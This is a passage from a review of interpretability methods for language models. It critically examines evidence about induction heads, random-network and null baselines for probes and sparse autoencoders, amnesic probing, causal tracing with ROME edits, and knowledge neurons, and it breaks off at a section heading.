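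They then chose prompts for which attribution credited the early head with the model's answer. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completed with "bottom". When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its apparent support for "bottom" hardly changed, so the head wasn't using the prompt to choose the word. Replacing the input of other highly ranked heads did change their support. The test covered one head in one small model, and the researchers searched for words that would expose the problem, but it shows that a large direct effect can be an artifact. Janiak and colleagues recommend checking such effects with activation patching and varied prompts.

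Earlier studies of self-repair measured compensation with direct logit attribution, which becomes less reliable further from the output. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this depth bias explains why every component known to compensate for an ablation is in a late layer. That is plausible, but layer order is a simpler partial explanation. Only later components can respond to an ablation, and researchers often ablate late heads. When they remove name movers 9.6 and 9.9 from GPT-2 small, only the layer 9 MLP and the last two layers can respond. Ahmad and colleagues' search also had some of the same depth bias, because they picked candidates by the words each one would promote or suppress if projected directly onto the scores.

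Other methods can give misleading locations too. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe read a conversation partner's inferred expertise best at layer 8 of a model, but changing the activations there did not affect the model's behavior. Changes began to affect it only near layer 36. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) rechecked a method that had located "bias heads" mainly in late layers. None of its eight versions of the analysis, across two models, found the heads concentrated there, and seven placed them earlier than chance would.

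### Induction heads and a coincidence in training

The best-known argument from training order is about induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "Durs" was followed by "leys" earlier in a passage and "Durs" appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier "leys" and raises the score of "leys" as the next token. The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token to the next one. These two heads are a real example of the chain from A to B, and direct logit attribution would attribute the prediction only to the induction head.

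Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured it with loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Loss is usually lower late in a text, so their score was the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens.

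"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training and measured how much lower each model's loss was on the 500th token of its context than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 within a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed about the same. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, showed none of these changes.

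The changes in individual predictions also looked like copying. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing repeats of "The Dursleys". They got worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Olsson and colleagues gave several reasons for caution. They had only 15 checkpoints for the large models, which makes a coincidence in timing less surprising. Models might also learn in this window to combine layers in general, which would produce both induction heads and other mechanisms for in-context learning. And a constant score later in training doesn't mean the mechanism behind it stays the same.

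To go beyond coincidence, they changed the models so that induction heads could form more easily. A head normally decides how much to attend to a token by matching against a vector called the token's key. In the modified models, each head could mix in the key of the token before:

new key = s × this token's key + (1 − s) × the previous token's key

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. With this change, even one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. This is better evidence than the original coincidence because the researchers changed the timing themselves. But the change would also help any other mechanism that needs to know which token came before.

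Their strongest evidence came from ablation. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning disappeared when they removed the induction heads. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, and they graded their best evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
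| Contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Four years later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still says the timing helps provide causal evidence that a single checkpoint can't. It argues that ablating a head in the finished model shows whether the model depends on the head now, not whether the head's formation caused the ability to develop. That distinction is right, but timing alone only suggests what to test, and the evidence about formation comes from changing the models.

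### What later ablations found

People also use "in-context learning" more specifically to mean few-shot learning, which is doing a new task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested whether induction heads are responsible for this ability in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

Researchers compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output seems to encode the task compactly. To find the function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming a country's capital. They then inserted that average into the model as it processed a prompt whose example answers had been shuffled. A head scored highly if this raised the probability of the right answer.

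Induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlap. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both scores. But heads at the top of one ranking were typically around the 90th to 95th percentile of the other, so ablating one group could remove some of the other's function. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top induction heads without sparing the top function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than it did when they ablated random heads. In models with over a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads did about as little damage as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did substantial damage.

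The loss-based score gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function-vector heads, although the difference shrank in larger models. The two studies measured different abilities, so they conflict less than they seem to.

The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on few-shot tasks, but selected induction heads by where those heads attend in repeated random text. They used different tasks for selection and testing, which reduces the problem. They also left heads that score highly on both measures intact, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two functions makes those heads useful.

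In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, around the time few-shot accuracy began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared at about step 16,000. The timing suggests that induction heads drive few-shot learning, but ablations of the finished models implicate function-vector heads. Both findings can be true, because function-vector heads formed too late to explain the first rise in accuracy but may have taken over afterwards. Many of them had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning induction helps the model develop the later mechanism.

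Newer tests on small models also give mixed results for induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated the strongest induction head in each of several models and tested copying from the prompt. This hurt copying clearly more than ablating random heads did in three OPT and Pythia models, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP in the same layer hurt copying as much or more.

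### Training without the coincidence

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested the stepping-stone idea more directly in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training a billion-parameter model with little incentive to copy. Whenever a pair of tokens repeated an earlier pair, they left the second token of the repeat out of the training loss, which excluded 31.7% of tokens. By step 5,000, the model could continue repeated random sequences only 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. A model trained with the same number of tokens left out at random scored 93.5%, so the drop wasn't caused by training on fewer tokens.

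The researchers then gave both fully trained models 34 few-shot tasks that can't be solved by copying, such as naming capitals. Average accuracy was 19.5% with copying suppressed and 20.6% with normal training. The right answer sometimes appeared among the examples, which helps a model that copies. With those cases excluded, the model with copying suppressed scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%. The ability to do these tasks appeared at a similar point in training in both models, although only one head in the modified model became a strong induction head by the study's measure, compared with 12 in the normal one. There was no abrupt change like the one Olsson and colleagues had seen.

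So a burst of induction heads isn't necessary for this kind of few-shot learning. But the modified model could still copy to some extent, and it did worse on most tasks that required copying, so the result doesn't show that induction is useless. The main results also come from one training run per condition, and accuracy was low on many tasks.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, reach a more favorable conclusion about the link between induction heads and in-context learning. They identified the training texts that most influenced these heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, then retrained the models with some of those texts removed or duplicated. The heads formed later when the texts were removed and earlier when they were duplicated, while removing or duplicating random texts had little effect. In-context learning changed in the same direction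 as the heads, and the researchers call this direct causal evidence of a link.

But they measured in-context learning with a version of the loss-based score. Şahin and colleagues found that this score mostly reflects copying, and that its sudden jump disappears when copying can't predict the tokens being compared. The influential texts were also highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code, and could have taught the models to use context in other ways too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible. Together, the studies support the claim that induction heads help models predict repeated text, but they give much less support to the claim that these heads drive few-shot learning in larger models.

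### Is this the human preference for late or well-timed causes?

In laboratory studies, when two events were both needed for an outcome, people tended to pick the later one as the cause. Direct logit attribution similarly favors B in the chain from A to B, but the resemblance may be superficial, because the method favors B due to how it calculates credit, regardless of what the researcher finds intuitive. A list of circuits full of late heads is therefore not evidence that researchers share the preference for later causes, although that preference could make them slower to question the list.

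The induction-head case may be closer to human judgment, though no experiment has tested this interpretation. Two abrupt changes in the same short window are easy to notice and seem to need a common explanation. Function-vector heads strengthened gradually over most of training, so there was no single moment to connect them with an ability. Olsson and colleagues treated the coincidence with caution, listing rival explanations and calling their evidence for large models correlational. Yet by 2025 Yin and Steinhardt described induction heads as the prevailing explanation of few-shot learning, which the 2022 study had not measured directly. The timing may have helped the claim spread, but using one name for two abilities may have helped too.

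## Covariation tested against random and null models

Researchers connected induction heads with in-context learning partly because the two appeared together during training. Many other claims rest on similar covariation, in which a component is active when a concept or behavior is present. Judging such a claim requires knowing how often an unrelated component would show the same pattern. Several studies have measured this by applying standard methods to random directions, random labels and networks with random weights.

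### Labels from top examples

A common way to label a neuron is to collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, Google's 2018 language model. The top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described someone taking out an object, such as a business card. Someone who had used only the Quora questions might have concluded that the neuron responds to songs.

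To see how common this was, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences from four datasets. Each set was the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in activation space, or ten sentences picked at random. The annotators didn't know whether a set was a top ten or a random pick.

| Set of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
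| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Picked at random | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were real, but random directions produced them as often as neurons did, so a pattern in the sentences that most activate a neuron is not evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit. The patterns also changed with the dataset, and neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

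Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the vector space, so the group of sentences furthest along a direction differs between datasets. Within each dataset, 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs tested did show a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose, but only 7.4% showed a steady trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

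Top examples also leave out half of the comparison behind ΔP. They show how often the concept is present when the neuron is very active, but not when the neuron is quiet.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets to avoid the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its own results may escape it because the top prompts for each neuron came from at least two parts of a varied text collection. The paper also studied neurons that promote one particular next token, which should behave more consistently than most. Two sources is a low minimum, though, and the paper accepts that the illusion could still occur.

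### Good scores from random networks

Researchers often label sparse autoencoder features in the same way, except that a language model reads the texts that activate a feature and describes them. A model then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. If the predictions are accurate, the feature gets a high interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. The random models had learned nothing about language, yet in many settings their features scored about as well on automated interpretability metrics as those of the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave a word a new random vector every time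 it occurred.

That control suggests that features can score well by responding to single words. A random network still starts with the same vector each time it processes the same word, and its layers preserve much of that information. A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe correctly. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, which suggests that they were more abstract. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and the scores did distinguish the two better when the models were small.

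In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tried the opposite control, keeping a trained model and making parts of the autoencoder random. They report that these baselines matched ordinary autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and on an editing test (0.73 versus 0.72), where the aim is to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. Intervention tests can therefore need a random baseline too.

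However, the baseline that did best was only partly random. Its directions started at random values but could move during training, as long as their cosine similarity to the starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction at that limit has a new component 0.6 times its length, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variance that one type of autoencoder reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and editing scores for another type fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. A high score therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found meaningful features, but learning clearly made some difference. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

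### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe can succeed because the model's activations make a property easy to read, or because the probe has memorized the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell the difference. Suppose a probe has to identify each word's part of speech from 45 options. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 labels at random and keeps it in every sentence. The random labels follow no rule of grammar, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined:

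selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, an earlier language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because the second probe also learned most of the random labels, its accuracy was weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. With the linear probe, the first layer had higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

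Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model, and it scored 74.48% on random labels. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. This seems right, because a probe can memorize labels for words only if the activations differ between those words.

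Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

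### Readable but unused

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, high selectivity indicates that a representation encodes a property. The model may still not use that property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the models started with. In a similar model that started with random vectors, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

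In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from BERT's activations and measured how well BERT could still predict words, to test directly whether BERT uses that property. To remove it, they trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until new probes did little better than guessing the most common answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

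Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could tell 85% of the time whether a word began a phrase, but removing that information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. This test was easy because BERT could see the words it was predicting. When they hid the words, removing the information lowered accuracy only slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. The information may also matter in earlier layers. Across six properties, they found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it lowered BERT's accuracy, although six properties are too few to rule one out.

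The random control later revealed a problem with the removal method. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests and also tried mean projection, which deletes only one direction per category, based on the difference between that category's average vector and the average of the rest. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each removal, with the result for random directions in brackets. Accuracy before removal was 94%.

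| Information removed | Original study | Same method, repeated | Mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 7% (12%) | 9% (5%) | 79% (94%) |
| Detailed parts of speech | 12% (56%) | 15% (5%) | 65% (94%) |
| Broad parts of speech | 62% (90%) | 73% (90%) | 87% (94%) |

In two of the three repeated tests, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the property. This is unsurprising because the method made 765 or more deletions in those tests, and BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions. With mean projection, a better method, random deletions did almost nothing, while targeted deletions clearly did damage. These results support the original conclusion that BERT uses this grammatical information, which the repeated tests alone could not. A targeted deletion can still remove other properties that correlate with the intended one.

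### Averages that hide opposite effects

Researchers usually report an average over many prompts, and an average can be accurate without describing most of the cases. Suppose a researcher ablates a feature on 100 prompts like the John and Mary sentence. In 60 prompts the repeated name comes first, and the ablation lowers the logit difference by 2. In the other 40 it comes second, and the ablation raises the logit difference by 1. The average change is:

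(60 × −2 + 40 × 1) / 100 = −0.8

The researcher would conclude that the feature supports the right answer, but that conclusion would be wrong for 40% of the prompts. If the model stayed the same but the repeated name came first in only a third of the prompts, the average would be zero and the feature would seem irrelevant.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, describes two real cases. In one, a sparse autoencoder feature seemed important for the John and Mary task as a whole but was active only when the repeated name came first. In the other, steering a model toward an opinion on gun rights worked smoothly on average but had the opposite effect on a significant fraction of examples.

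The note recommends reporting the variance along with the mean. Checking how much of the variance comes from a known factor, such as the order of the names, can also help. But the note warns against trying many ways to divide the data, because eventually one of them will show a pattern by chance.

### The dead salmon

When researchers run many tests without correcting for the number of tests, some results can look significant by chance. In a well-known example from neuroscience, a group in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis, which tested many spots in the brain without this correction, found some whose activity was significantly related to the task. If a researcher tests 1,000 spots that have no real relationship to the task, and accepts any result that would occur by chance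 less than 5% of the time, about 50 will pass.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has the same problem. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the weak correlations, but it would not rule out a probe that beats chance by a wide margin and does no better on a trained network than on a random one.

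Their proposed remedy is to state a null hypothesis, such as "a network with random weights would give this result too", and test it. The researcher applies the same method to many random networks and computes:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If three of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none matches the trained one.

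Méloux and colleagues tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each:

- **Sentiment:** Every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks.
- **Parts of speech:** Only the middle layers were significantly better.
- **Locations of places:** A probe predicted latitude and longitude from the trained word vectors of a small Pythia model before any layer had processed them, explaining about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, while trained layers improved it slightly. By the final layers the trained model was clearly ahead.

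The comparison with the salmon is imperfect, because the salmon's brain held no information about the photographs, whereas a random BERT does receive the review. Every result from the salmon was false, but a word like "terrible" leaves a trace in the random BERT that a probe can find. The probe's result is correct, but it doesn't show that training taught the network to represent sentiment. Méloux and colleagues make a similar point about parts of speech. The layers that failed the test do contain that information, but much of it was already in the word vectors. A non-significant result also doesn't prove that training added nothing, especially since the later layers were trending upward on sentiment.

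The choice of null matters for the same reason. Randomizing all the model's weights tests whether training made any difference. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomizing the layers, as in the test on places, tests what the trained layers add. Shuffling the labels only tests whether the probe's score is better than chance.

### The 2026 post-mortem

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tried to study how language models represent abstract categories, for example that a Labradoodle is a dog. They used two established methods and report in *LLMs Explain't* that both failed their controls.

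One method treats a head's attention from "Labradoodle" to "dog" as a sign that the head represents the relationship between them. This assumes that the vector at a word's position still stands for that word in later layers. But by the middle layers, the vectors had become much less similar to the original word vectors. When the researchers shuffled the word vectors or swapped positions, the attention maps still looked linguistically structured, so that appearance is not evidence that a head represents a relationship between words. The paper gives no figures for this part, so it's hard to judge how similar the maps were.

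The other method predicts properties that people associate with a word, such as "has four legs", from the model's vector for the word. Researchers often treat accurate predictions as evidence that the model has that knowledge. On one dataset, the method scored 0.25 with the real properties, 0.10 with shuffled ones and 0.01 with random noise. Shuffling cut the score by more than half on all three datasets that Abdelhalim and colleagues used, so their figures don't support their claim that the shuffled properties scored nearly as high as the real ones.

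Their point about the maximum possible score is stronger. Predicting the real properties from themselves scored only 0.27, and predicting the shuffled properties from themselves scored 0.13. The shuffled properties therefore reached about three quarters of their maximum without any meaningful content. In another control, the researchers replaced each word's correct category with a random one, and the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. But they left all the other properties intact, so one would expect a small drop. These controls show that a high score isn't enough to establish what a model has learned. They don't show that its word vectors lack meaning, since the real properties were much easier to predict than the shuffled ones.

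### What each control adds

Each control rules out a different explanation for a correlation, so passing one says little about the others.

| Control passed | What the result then supports |
|---|---|
| The pattern appears in several varied datasets | The label predicts the component's activity on these kinds of text |
| The pattern is stronger than for random directions | The pattern has something to do with this component in particular |
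| The probe does much better on real labels than on random ones | The probe is reading the property, not only memorizing answers |
| The trained network does better than random networks | Training added something to what the input already provides |
| The effect is similar in each subgroup | The average describes typical cases |
| Removing the property hurts more than removing random directions | The model uses the property, or something that correlates with it, at that point |

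Only the last control involves changing the model's activations and measuring its behavior, so only that one supports a causal claim. A feature could pass all the others and still have no effect on the output.

### Uses that don't need a cause

Correlations are still a good way to find hypotheses. A model may have tens of thousands of sparse autoencoder features, and a researcher can't run careful experiments on all of them. Top-activating examples and probes help the researcher choose where to start, and a wrong label does little harm if the researcher then tests it with an ablation. Méloux and colleagues say their framework isn't meant for this kind of exploratory work.

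Some practical uses don't need a causal claim. Joshi and colleagues give the example of activations that predict whether a model will refuse a request. Someone who only wants advance warning of a refusal doesn't need to know whether those activations cause it.

A monitor needs the correlation to hold on new inputs. If most of the refused requests in its training data were about violence, a probe might learn to detect violence instead of refusal, and would then miss a refused request about fraud. A monitor therefore has to be tested on varied datasets, with separate results for each subgroup. Comparing the probe with one trained on a random network matters less, because the user doesn't care whether the signal comes from the network's training or from the wording of the request. But if the probe on the random network works just as well, a simple classifier that reads the text directly might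 do the same job.

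## Case reports: where facts are stored in language models

For three well-known claims, researchers changed a model's activations or weights instead of only looking for correlations, and the model's output changed as they had predicted. Two of the claims are about where a model stores facts, such as which city a landmark is in, and the third is about a method for finding where a model represents any variable. In each case, later tests supported a weaker claim than the original. The wording matters because the audit by Joshi and colleagues counts "stores" among the strongest causal verbs.

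### Causal tracing and fact editing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, claimed that GPT models store facts in the MLPs of their middle layers and recall them at the last token of the subject's name. For example, in the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the subject is "The Space Needle" and the right next word is "Seattle".

Their first evidence came from causal tracing, a kind of denoising that uses three runs:

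1. **Clean run:** The model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save its activations.
2. **Corrupted run:** They add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. **Restored run:** They repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one token.

The effect of an activation is the right answer's probability in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.05 with noise and 0.25 after restoration, the effect is 0.20.

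Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL and found that adding noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the model's state at the last subject token recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. Restoring the lowest layers' states no longer helped when the MLPs were held at their corrupted values. Holding attention at its corrupted values did not have a similar effect.

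They then tried to rewrite facts using a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the MLP's second weight matrix, W, as a memory that receives a vector k for the subject (the key) and returns a vector Wk with information about it (the value). ROME finds a new value v that makes the model give a chosen false answer, and then changes W so that the key returns v. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) gives a simplified form of the update:

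W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives v. A key at right angles to k gives the same value as before, so the edit should not affect unrelated subjects. The full method also adjusts for which keys are common in ordinary text.

Meng and colleagues tested this by editing 7,500 false facts into the model, for example that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The false answer became more probable than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalized best around layer 18, near the layer where causal tracing had found the largest effect. They took this match between editing and tracing as confirmation that the MLPs there store facts. But they had also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact. If that is right, an edit could succeed at a layer that never stored the original fact, so its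 success doesn't show where that fact was stored.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing results predict edit success for individual facts, using 652 facts that the model GPT-J completes correctly. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better at the layers where that fact has a large tracing effect. At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

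Those figures alone are weaker evidence than they seem, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

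Both studies' results can be right, because Meng and colleagues averaged over facts before comparing tracing with editing. On average, both methods point to early and middle layers. For individual facts, the tracing effect often peaks elsewhere, such as in layers 16 to 20, but an edit at layer 6 usually changes those facts too.

Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit can work at a layer where the fact isn't stored. Suppose layer 17 adds 5 to the logit for "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that ends up adding 9 to the logit for "Paris" will change the answer, even if layer 17 still contributes what it did before. Hase and colleagues suggest that edits override stored information in roughly this way, but they did not test the idea.

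Tracing still shows where the model carries information that later layers can use to recover the answer. Hase and colleagues credit it with revealing the role of the last subject token, where edits also work better on average than at other tokens. But they object to using an edit to confirm where information is located, because that is a different problem from finding where to intervene.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, agreed with this criticism of tracing. But they rejected Hase and colleagues' broader conclusion that understanding a mechanism may not help people change a model's behavior. They thought the problem was that ROME rests on an incomplete account of the mechanism, because it edits only MLPs and ignores attention.

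They also found that the edits were shallow. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to complete "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer" instead of "dentist", the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, the model still described Ottawa as the capital when the sentence began with "Ottawa". Meng and colleagues had already warned that edits work in only one direction, so the toothache example is more informative.

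Recent work gives more reasons to doubt that an edit replaces a stored fact:

- *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes an edited model that gave the new answer until the prompt also included the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" It then went back to its original answer.
- In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), models tended to give the edited answer even when the question contained "not".
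- *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) trained a single mask, which blocks selected parts of a model, on a small set of edits. It restored the original answer for over 80% of those edits and 70% of edits it had not been trained on. The paper argues that ROME and a related method, MEMIT, work by diverting attention and leave the stored facts in place.

*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) recovered original facts just by adding text before the prompt. The added text weakened the edit's contribution inside the model about as much for facts that did not come back as for facts that did, so the weakening alone does not explain the recovery. The paper says its analyses don't establish a causal mechanism.

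The tracing result has held up better. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. It found the same site at the last subject token, and disabling MLPs confirmed their role there. But the peak layer varies. *Moir* (2026), which still uses tracing to decide where to edit, found the peak at layer 4 in one Llama model. In Qwen3, the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions.

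There is therefore good evidence that MLPs at the last subject token help models recall facts, but much less evidence that a particular fact is stored in the layer with the largest tracing effect, or that this is the best layer to edit.

### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) claims more specifically that a handful of MLP neurons express each fact. It studies BERT using fill-in-the-blank prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __".

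To score a neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up the estimated effect of each step on the right answer's probability. With very small steps, the formula they give reduces to:

score = P(answer at the neuron's normal activation) − P(answer with the neuron at zero)

The score therefore estimates the effect of ablating one neuron with zeros. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly on most wordings of a fact, an average of 4.13 per fact. They supported the claim with several results:

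| Test | Knowledge neurons | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the answer's probability when set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% for highly active neurons |
| Change in the answer's probability when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% for highly active neurons |
| Average activation on texts that mention both the subject and the answer | 0.485 | 0.019 on texts that mention the subject but need not include the answer |
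| Success in changing a fact | 34.4% | 0% for random neurons |

The first result is partly a product of selection, because the researchers picked neurons whose removal should lower the answer's probability. The activation result depends less on that selection, since it used new texts from the web. There was also some evidence that the neurons were specific to their facts, as two facts of different kinds, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared an average of only 0.09 neurons.

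Meng and colleagues gave an early warning when they used the method to edit GPT-2 XL. After editing, the false answer was more probable than the true one in 28.7% of cases, up from 22.2% before any edit.

Niu and colleagues then applied the same search to grammar. In English, "this" and "that" go with singular nouns, and "these" and "those" with plural ones. The search found one neuron in BERT for the singular words and another for the plural words. It returned the plural neuron for every word pair with "these" or "those". Setting that neuron to zero also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less probable. By the standard used for facts, the two neurons would be knowledge neurons for grammatical number.

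But zeroing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which appears more often with plural nouns but can describe a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that such neurons store patterns of which words tend to occur together. Zeroing the neurons also rarely changed the model's choice. In the worst case, BERT's accuracy at choosing the right form fell from 100% to 94.8%. Niu and colleagues also cite earlier tests of factual edits on two other models, where editing knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time.

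Knowledge neurons may still hold some of the information about a fact. A defender could argue that grammar is also something a model learns and has to store somewhere, and the answers may have rarely changed because other neurons hold the same information. But neither point supports the idea that a fact is stored in about four neurons, and Dai and colleagues called their editing studies preliminary.

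*Darkness Visible* (2026) goes further and argues that knowledge neurons direct information without storing it. It repeated the search on 20 prompts that asked for different facts and found eight neurons that each appeared for at least 16 of the prompts. Zeroing the top 20 neurons for each prompt raised the right answer's probability by an average of 8 percentage points. This is surprising because neurons should score highly only if they support the answer, so the test is worth repeating on more prompts. The test also took each prompt's top 20 neurons from a single layer, whereas Dai and colleagues kept only neurons shared by several wordings of a fact.

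Other researchers still look for small units but define them differently. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that individual neurons have too little effect because facts are spread over many of them, so it uses sparse autoencoder features instead. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looks for neurons tied to one person or thing across many kinds of question, and tests whether they act as access points for retrieving facts. This is a more modest claim than the one from 2021, because an access point could be very important to recall without containing the facts.

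### Patching a direction

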